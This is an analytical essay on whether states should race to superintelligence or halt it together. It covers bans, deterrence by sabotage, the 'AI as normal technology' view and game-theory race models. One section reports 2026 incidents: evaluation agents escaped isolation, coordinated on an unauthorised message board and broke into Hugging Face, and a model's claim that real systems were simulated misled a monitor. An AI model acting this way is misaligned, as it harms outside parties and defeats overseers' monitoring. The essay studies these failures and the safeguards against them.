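Some supporters of racing expect superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so great that no other country could resist or catch up. Aschenbrenner illustrated the idea with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with better technology quickly defeated a large Iraqi army. But China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons. To dominate China, an AI system would have to overcome that deterrent, perhaps by finding China's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by running a missile defence that stopped every missile.

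Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because such methods could fail against countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues are less sure. They suggest that speculating about what superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum questioned the advantage of winning the race. One reason they gave is that a rival could steal the winning system through espionage and soon use it too. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2026 that the race may have no clear winner. At the end of that year, American companies led overall and Chinese companies led in open-weight models, which fits his view.

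The opening lines of the White House's Action Plan, as Asia Times quotes them, promise victory "just like we won the space race". The United States reached the moon first, but the Soviet Union kept its rockets, satellites and space stations. A similar victory in AI might bring prestige and profit without giving the winner any say over what the loser built next.

Supporters can reply that even a brief advantage would be enough if the winner used it to impose safety rules on everyone else. Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner's plan neglects the hard part. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States pulled ahead. Then either China would have to give in to American pressure, or the United States would have to disarm it at an acceptable cost.

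### Whether the reasons for racing make it too dangerous

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions behind racing are also reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act on it. If so, China's government would have a strong reason to sabotage or bomb American data centres before the work was finished. Both sides would accept a higher risk of losing control of their AI to avoid coming second. Whoever commanded the winning system might no longer need to obey their own country's courts and voters. If superintelligence gave no such advantage, these dangers would be smaller, but there would also be much less reason to race.

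One reply is that governments are less far-sighted than this. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, concede that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that neither power would lightly attack a nuclear-armed rival over computing that looked harmless. If they are right, war is less likely, but the case for racing is also weaker, because a Chinese government that does not believe in superintelligence is not racing to build it.

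Rendall and colleagues argue that by racing, the United States risks losing the race, starting a war that might turn nuclear, or losing control of AI altogether. They add that the United States might provoke the rival it fears. They find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement that "US-associated actors" have constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. American policy has not been consistent with a race either, since Washington has at times allowed Nvidia to sell powerful chips to China.

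Supporters of racing can answer that China's abilities matter more than its declared intentions, because a country three months behind could join a race to superintelligence at short notice and without announcing it. Dodge and Hochberg would add that American restraint is no safer, because if China would cheat on any agreement, all the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe would remain and China would be ahead.

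This last reply is their strongest, but it does not cover every alternative to racing. No state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. For the same reason, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest that whoever learns how to align advanced AI should likewise share the method with its rivals. The leader could do this without trusting China, but it would have to be confident that the method would not also make Chinese AI more powerful.

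## The view that rivals should stop short of superintelligence together

Supporters of a joint halt want every competitor to stop before reaching superintelligence, because they do not expect anyone to be able to control it. Rivals that only shared safety methods could still race to build it. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre predicts that superintelligence would "absorb and seek power rather than grant it". Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI. *Engineering the future*, a chapter in the essay's web edition, describes the American race with China as a contest over "which nation superintelligence gets first".

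### Where the line would run

Aguirre sorts AI systems by three properties. Autonomy is the ability to act without direction, generality is the range of tasks a system can take on, and intelligence is how well it does them. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but narrow. A small language model is general but not autonomous or especially capable. AlphaGo excelled at Go but could do nothing else. Aguirre would allow all of these. Systems strong in two properties would need careful management. Governments would forbid systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable people, which Aguirre calls artificial general intelligence (AGI).

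Aguirre calls the permitted systems "Tool AI" and expects their developers to guarantee human control. People would make the important decisions themselves. Where a system acts on its own, its developer would have to state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that figure, much as engineers estimate a machine's time between failures. Aguirre hopes that developers will eventually prove mathematically that, for example, a person can always shut a system down. In 2025 such proofs were possible only for short programs and simple properties.

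Some models would be hard to classify, such as China's GLM 5.3. It is a general model and attacked Firefox skilfully without human input, but such agents still need human judgement in most professional work. One regulator could reasonably call it a tool that needs careful management, while another could say it had already exceeded the limit in cybersecurity.

### Limits on computing power

Computing power is easier to measure than autonomy or intelligence, so Aguirre would start there. Companies would report how much they use to train and run their models, and governments would cap both. A cap on training alone would not be enough, because a company could train a model just below the limit and then run a million copies of it. Only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so governments could require them to build the limits into the hardware, as phone makers do with security features.

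Aguirre would also make developers of systems that combined the three properties strictly liable, so they would have to pay for any harm the system caused, however careful they had been. Developers of narrower or more controllable systems would be protected from strict liability. This would give companies a financial reason to sell advisers rather than autonomous agents, offsetting some of the commercial pressure towards agents that Gwern describes. Finally, developers would have to prove that the most capable systems were safe and controllable before building or releasing them.

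### What people would give up

The main drawback of stopping short would be delay. Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but argues that biologists and doctors with good tools could achieve most of what people want from AGI. If AGI did offer something more, people could build it later, once they knew how to do so safely, and almost everyone would still benefit. They would not have that chance after an irreversible disaster.

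This argument is strong if the risk of disaster is large, but the harm from waiting is greater than it implies. About 60 million people die each year, and those who died during a ten-year delay would not benefit from anything that came later. No one knows how many of them superintelligence would have saved.

Companies could not replace most human workers, although Aguirre still expects permitted tools to displace many. The public would lose some free models, because users can remove the safeguards from any model whose weights they can download. Restricting open-weight models would hurt China most, since it leads in them, and could make Beijing less willing to agree.

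Aguirre denies that governments would give up security. *Engineering the future* proposes that the United States replace any "Manhattan project" for AGI with an Apollo programme for controllable AI. The programme would include secure chips, software without exploitable flaws and methods of proving that an off switch works. These would protect a country against hackers whatever its rivals did, but not against a rival that built superintelligence in secret, so the proposal still depends on other countries stopping too.

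### From an open letter to a bill and a lawsuit

The Future of Life Institute published a statement on October 22, 2025, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The ban would stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The signatories included AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The AI Safety Newsletter soon reported more than 50,000 signatures.

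The institute also polled Americans and found that 64% opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the existing, unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't support this, because the 95% includes anyone who was undecided or wanted only light rules. The 64% is better evidence of support for a ban, but people might answer differently if they expected China to keep developing it.

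Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned this idea into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, justifies the bill by citing recent failures of control. In one, it says, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop development if it advanced faster than their safeguards, but that none had taken meaningful steps to keep the promise.

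*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that defines superintelligence in two ways, as AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks and as AI that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. OpenAI's GPT-4 probably used about twice that many in 2023, so the pause would affect every leading American developer. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules, and companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

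In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They also want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere. But the American ban would not wait for those agreements, so the United States would at first restrain itself unilaterally. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI, a group that supports a ban in Britain, is working with legislators in other countries on similar laws.

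Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court on November 12, 2026, to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. They relied on a California law against unfair competition and on warnings by the companies' leaders. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, and the development of AGI or superintelligence. No court had ruled on these claims by the day after the filing. Even a complete victory would not bind the five American companies' Chinese rivals.

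Legal pressure may already have had some effect. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. A leading company can therefore stop some work without waiting for its rivals, at least for a while.

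### What the heads of AI companies proposed

On September 12, 2026, days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over the dangers of the race, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. He wanted to pace progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (quoted in Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories took this position within nine hours, despite years of feuds.

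Hassabis and Amodei had supported a slowdown earlier in the year, but only if others joined. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Hassabis said in January that he would back a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. In February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries also slowed down. If every company holds this view, they can all keep racing indefinitely while each waits for the others to slow down.

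Amodei's September plan suggests how rivals might begin to cooperate. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, with offices, access badges and company laptops, to monitor its safety practices (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. Democratic governments would then help their companies coordinate and also seek cooperation from authoritarian governments. Amodei acknowledged that China would be difficult to persuade, but he is more hopeful about international cooperation in this plan than in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

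It is still a plan to slow down, and Amodei expects that progress "will still seem fast". Sanders rejects this approach, saying that people racing towards a cliff should brake, not merely "ease up on the gas pedal". The difference matters most if nobody works out how to control superintelligence. A slowdown gives researchers more time to do so but, unlike a ban, would still let a company go ahead if they failed.

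### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might also hold each other back without trusting one another. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which either superpower could answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. The argument has four steps:

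1. A state that built superintelligence and controlled it could dominate its rivals. If it lost control, its rivals would be in danger along with everyone else.
2. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not they expect it to stay under control.
3. They have ways to do so. They can spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training runs, launch cyberattacks on its data centres or the power supply and, as a last resort, bomb them.
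4. Each state knows that the others would do this, so none makes an open bid for dominance.

Katzke and Futerman list likely sabotage among the dangers of racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree that sabotage is likely, but think it could stop the race before it reaches superintelligence. They argue that the threat of sabotage already exists and that governments should make it more stable, for example by making clear how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

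The threat of sabotage has to be quite reliable to deter a government from trying to build superintelligence. Suppose the government values winning at 100, being sabotaged at minus 50 and not trying at zero. Trying is worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is more than two in three. Suppose also that its rival has a 90% chance of noticing the project in time, a 90% chance of deciding to act and an 80% chance of succeeding. Although each figure is high, together they give only about a 65% chance of stopping the project, so the government would go ahead.

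Noticing the project may be the hardest part. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what is being trained there, and a better algorithm might bring a sudden advance with no new construction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on espionage to find what satellites miss. Aschenbrenner's complaint about weak security at American laboratories supports them, since spies who can steal a model can probably also learn what its makers are planning. But a state that fears sabotage will improve its security, and its rivals will then learn less.

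A government also seems unlikely to carry out the threat, since bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war. Proponents reply that the government could begin with secret sabotage and use force only if that failed. A threat of sabotage is more believable, but sabotage may achieve less. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium. An AI developer with backup copies of its model might recover faster than Iran did.

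Sabotage could also lead to war by mistake. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, and a nervous government might blame an enemy. An attack on a power station that supplied a data centre might look like the start of an invasion. The measures that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend would reduce these risks, and they can fairly argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not the practice has a name. But deterrence by sabotage requires a state to strike first, based on a forecast about a rival's research, whereas under nuclear deterrence a state retaliates only after an attack, which is hard to miss.

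Even if the threat worked perfectly, it would prevent only a bid for dominance. Companies could still stop requiring human approval for everyday decisions, as Alder and Birch did in the freight example. States would also have to agree on what counts as a bid, and legislators have the same difficulty in deciding what to ban.

### Telling a tool from an agent in law

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the Sanders-Casar bill would outlaw systems already in use. The bill forbids superintelligence and any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" it. The first trait is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors said in September that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI". In November, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models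 were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

Supporters might answer that a ban on precursors has to cover some existing systems, because a ban on finished superintelligence alone would come too late. That is reasonable, but it means giving up much more than the Statement on Superintelligence suggests. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement. It would leave most AI products alone, though a court would still have to decide when a coding assistant becomes an automated researcher.

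A limit on computing power avoids such arguments, but it could rule out a very large model that only answers questions while allowing a smaller one that hacks computers without supervision. Developers can also turn a permitted adviser into an agent without retraining it, by writing an ordinary program that carries out the model's advice, gives it the result and prompts it for the next step. A regulator would therefore have to monitor how people use models as well as how companies train them.

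### Keeping a ban in force

The ban in the Sanders-Casar bill would be permanent, and the one in the Statement on Superintelligence would last until its two conditions were met. Either ban would probably become harder to enforce over time. Suppose the cap on training is a tenth of the computing power needed for superintelligence, and better algorithms halve the amount needed every year. After a little more than three years, a developer could build superintelligence without exceeding the cap. Governments would have to keep lowering it, making previously legal models illegal.

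The small number of chip makers helps enforcement now, but if China builds its own supply chain, limits built into American-designed chips will not bind Chinese developers unless Beijing imposes them too. The participants would also need to check on one another for as long as the ban lasted.

Each government would have to keep wanting the ban. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The paper replies with a game-theoretic model in which a joint moratorium can serve each state's own interest if loss of control would be harmful enough. But leaders' beliefs about that harm can change. Over 20 years, a ban would have to last through ten American Congresses and at least five presidential elections, any of which could bring in people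 who think the danger is exaggerated.

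## The view that ordinary institutions and self-interest keep AI a tool

Some people think AI can stay under human control without a treaty, a ban or a decisive lead for either side. They expect control to come from the institutions that already keep cars, aircraft and medicines tolerably safe, such as regulators, courts, insurers and customers who refuse to buy products that don't work. The best-known case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

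Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. They compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed societies profoundly but over decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They worry a good deal about job losses, surveillance and concentrated power, and much less about AI escaping human control.

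### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay defines capability as what a system can do and power as the ability to change one's surroundings. In their account, people lose control of AI when capable systems acquire power and then use it against human interests. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can prevent AI from acquiring power, so they work on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on preventing AI from acquiring power. For example, an AI system might choose drug doses better than any pharmacist, but it has no power over patients until a hospital connects it to the system that orders drugs. The hospital also decides which doses it may order without a signature.

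Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give AI systems new responsibilities slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A company usually tries a new system on small tasks and extends its duties only if it does well. They imagine asking a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let anything similar run a factory.

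Epoch AI's finding that none of six leading models could take over its staff's jobs fits this account, but what is happening at the AI companies fits it less well. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. Building the next generation of AI is surely a consequential task, though, and the people who do it adopt new models very quickly. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI researcher, told senators that AI now writes almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. He guessed that there was a 50% chance of AI doing the whole research process by the end of 2028.

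### Control that costs little time

On one point Narayanan and Kapoor agree with those who expect competition to end human control. They think a person who must approve every decision will either become a rubber stamp or lose business to a less careful competitor, as Alder and Birch feared in the freight example. But they regard such approval as an extreme form of control, and engineers have many others. Alder could have used several of them:

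| Method | How it works | What Alder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | A system has only the access its task requires | Let the pricing agent read costs but not pay carriers |
| Circuit breaker | The system stops when a measurement passes a limit | Halt all quotes if losses exceed $50,000 in an hour |
| Reversible actions | People can undo what the system did | Book only carriers that allow free cancellation for a day |
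| Escalation | The system passes risky or doubtful cases to a person | Send every hazardous cargo to a reviewer |
| Auditing | People check how well the system meets its goals | Examine a sample of last week's routes |

Except for escalation, these methods add little or no delay. A loss limit acts instantly, so neither Alder nor Birch could win customers by removing one. Nuclear power stations already work similarly, with automatic systems handling events too fast for people while operators keep control of the plant as a whole. But a limit catches only the kinds of error its designers thought of, and a good reviewer sometimes notices one that nobody expected.

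### Why competitors would pay for control

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market forces will be the main reason AI stays under human control, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and became the market leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and planned to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture.

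Three or four companies are a small sample, and Waymo also had the backing of Google's wealthy parent company. Cruise's case depended on a regulator that could revoke its licence, so it is better evidence for markets and regulators together than for markets alone. Narayanan and Kapoor would not object, since they want regulation where markets fall short.

Companies also have long experience of controlling employees they cannot fully trust, because a single employee can ruin the business. Narayanan and Kapoor would adapt some of the same protections to AI, such as limits on access to confidential data. A bank can limit a trader's bets and have someone else check the accounts without knowing whether the trader is honest. But banks sometimes neglect these controls while profits look good. Barings collapsed in 1995 after it let Nick Leeson both make and settle trades.

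The argument from self-interest also applies to armies and ruling parties, although Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. A commander cannot plan around a weapon that might ignore an order to stop, which is one reason armed forces set reliability requirements. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego similarly doubted that China's government, which severely restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue agents loose in its tightly controlled economy. Senator Joni Ernst had argued that China would not pause if the United States did. Both could be right, because China can insist on obedient AI and still build it as fast as possible.

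Wanting obedient AI also doesn't mean knowing how to make it. If the Communist Party did make obedient AI, that AI would obey the Party, which is the outcome Amodei fears. Self-interest gives each operator a reason to control its own systems, but not to protect the people those systems are used against.

If the argument is correct, competitors will invest in controlling their AI because control helps them win. Gwern and Hendrycks would expect them to drop any safeguard that slows them down. In summer 2026, several AI companies discovered that their safeguards had failed. Their actions before and after these discoveries provide a test of the two predictions.

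### The break-ins by AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well agents running its models could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at the safety groups METR and Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

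OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models entered the systems of outside organisations, and urged other laboratories to look for similar cases. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner, which had left the internet connection open by mistake. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Meta also reported a break-in by one of its models.

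Impossible tasks were a major cause of the attack on Hugging Face. Before July, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents rarely gave up, and training had sometimes rewarded them for getting around restrictions. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, but they had misunderstood the scoring, so the attack did not improve their results.

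OpenAI had also run the test without protections that its customers receive. When it later repeated the test with the standard ChatGPT setup, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Its current monitoring would have alerted staff over a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

People also missed warnings. An OpenAI team had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. After an outage in early July, engineers repaired the affected system and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing.

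Anthropic at first described its cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude's instructions had said it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic withdrew that account in September after a longer investigation. It now thinks the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. It could not find a single root cause in their training.

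### What the companies fixed and what competition had to do with it

OpenAI paused an important stage of training for the models it planned to release, delayed its Astra model and moved staff to safety work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI staff who receive the most severe alarms must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests and its riskier training, installed a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test, and set conditions for outside testers.

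This is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and it seems to have weakened OpenAI's competitive position only modestly. GPT-6 Astra went on to lead the Epoch Capabilities Index until November. Courts and prosecutors added some pressure. Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, and a nonprofit later sued to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers.

The repairs reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In a simulated test modelled on the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Customers' versions have additional safeguards, so these figures do not describe ordinary use. Still, a company would not keep an employee who broke into a stranger's computer on three out of ten difficult assignments.

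Nobody has properly investigated whether competition helped cause the break-ins. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI not to cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well the company responded. OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack, so it was not rushing that model to market.

Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that in spring 2026 it was producing training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10%. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This is strong evidence for the self-interest argument, because a leading company slowed down to repair its safeguards months before any public embarrassment. But it had first let production get ahead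 of vetting, and competition is the most likely reason, although Anthropic does not say so.

Anthropic also asks for a verifiable way to pace the whole industry, to guard against "race-to-the-bottom dynamics". This suggests that it does not expect caution to win customers every time, though it might also want its rivals to slow down.

### Ordinary failures or a growing gap

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar, who works for the security company Sophos, treats the break-ins as failures of containment and thinks the basic security practices of the past three decades still decide the outcome. Much of the evidence supports this. One laboratory restarted a test too soon and another relied on a partner who had left a connection open, and both then added standard security precautions. The same basics can stop attackers who use AI. At the Senate hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the security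 firm Dragos described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, that failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

Other researchers think control is falling behind. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports their view that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, told the senators that models are advancing faster than the tools for monitoring them. He said one OpenAI model was already reasoning a year earlier in a form that people could not fully understand, and that nobody has a reliable solution.

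Anthropic's results are the best support for this reading. Its pre-release audits had not warned of misbehaviour this severe. When it ran a new monitor over the old records, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's written claim that the systems under attack were simulated. Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on monitoring, but unlike a traditional circuit breaker, a monitor that reads a model's explanations can be misled by them.

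Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, place themselves between the security specialists and the AI safety researchers. Their position seems about right for the events of 2026. Familiar precautions would probably have prevented most of the damage, so the agents were not beyond control. But two of the richest and most safety-conscious AI companies had not taken those precautions in time, and people outside the companies were harmed as a result.

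### Where self-interest stops working

Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decision to continue the test. A company has too little reason to prevent harm that falls on others. Suppose a monitor costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious break-in from 5% to 1%. A break-in would cost the company $100 million and outsiders $400 million. The company would save an average of only $4 million a year, so it would not buy the monitor, even though the company and outsiders together would save $20 million. If the law made the company pay for all the damage, it would buy the monitor.

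Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this problem. They point to American clothing factories, meatpackers and steamboats, whose owners neglected safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley is planning a bill that would similarly make AI companies liable for attacks by their agents, against the wishes of much of the Republican Party and the White House. At the hearing the article covers, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that existing negligence and consumer laws may already apply. Criminal laws fit less well because they usually require proof that a person intended the harm.

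The gap is harder to close between countries. Narayanan and Kapoor see no clear reason to expect countries to race to neglect safety, because a country that adopts AI carelessly will suffer most of the accidents itself. They compare AI with nuclear power, which produced no arms race and met strong local opposition. The argument about accidents holds for hospitals and self-driving cars, but an agent with an internet connection can do damage anywhere, and the victims may not be able to vote or sue in the country it came from.

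Self-interest is also a weak safeguard when a failure becomes apparent only after wide use. A car crash is easy to blame on the car. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media was different, because researchers still dispute how much harm its recommendation systems do, and meanwhile TikTok pushed its competitors to rely on them more. Trying AI on small tasks first doesn't help if the trial looks safe but wider use is not. In aviation, investigators can compel airlines to hand over evidence, so the whole industry can learn from one crash. Investigators had no such power over AI companies in 2026. Two advocates of a federal investigator for AI, quoted in Common Dreams, say that as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face attack did so with OpenAI's consent.

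The last weakness is that a rival can skip safeguards that customers cannot see. Buyers notice when an agent deletes their files, but they cannot easily tell whether its developer spent a month checking training environments, so a competitor that skips those checks may lose no customers. Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* objects that developers still largely decide for themselves how to test their models and what to disclose.

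Criminals can skip safeguards. OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to slowly adopt AI. They would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict the models, but they admit that governments have been reluctant to invest. Gaudette told the senators that many small and midsize American water and power companies still lack the staff and money to monitor their own networks.

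## Whether a race rewards taking less care

A race may do little harm if careful developers win customers, as people who trust self-interest expect, but the race itself is a danger if careless developers finish sooner and win the prize. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In most of their models a race can reward carelessness, especially when the rivals are close, precautions slow developers down, and losing seems nearly as bad as a disaster. The models differ most on whether it helps if rivals know about each other.

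### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

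A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − Δ. It compares two options:

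1. If it overtakes, its payoff is its own chance of success, which is just under s − Δ.
2. If it stays back, its payoff is the leader's chance of success multiplied by the value of a rival's success, which is s(1 − e).

The follower stays back if s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake. It therefore chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. This is also the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. With a lead of 0.2, it produces these results:

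| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The follower does not win in any of these cases. The leader drops precautions only because the follower could otherwise overtake it.

The formula gives some support both to people who want to win the race and to people who want rivals to cooperate. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader becomes completely safe if its lead grows from 0.2 to 0.5. The same happens if the lead stays at 0.2 and enmity falls to 0.2, for example because the winner credibly promises to share the benefits.

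A lead in this model is the leader's head start divided by the time a developer would save by dropping every precaution. A lead of 0.2 means that the follower could catch up by giving up a fifth of all possible precautions. If dropping every precaution would save 15 months, the three-month American lead over China would be 0.2. If it would save only two months, the same lead would be 1.5, and the leader could be completely safe at any enmity up to 1. So if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that many forms of control take little time, even a short lead gives the leader time to take precautions.

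### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is random. They compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with an enmity of 0.5 and assumes that the largest possible difference in capability equals what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

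| What teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every row, except when skill matters much more than shortcuts and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

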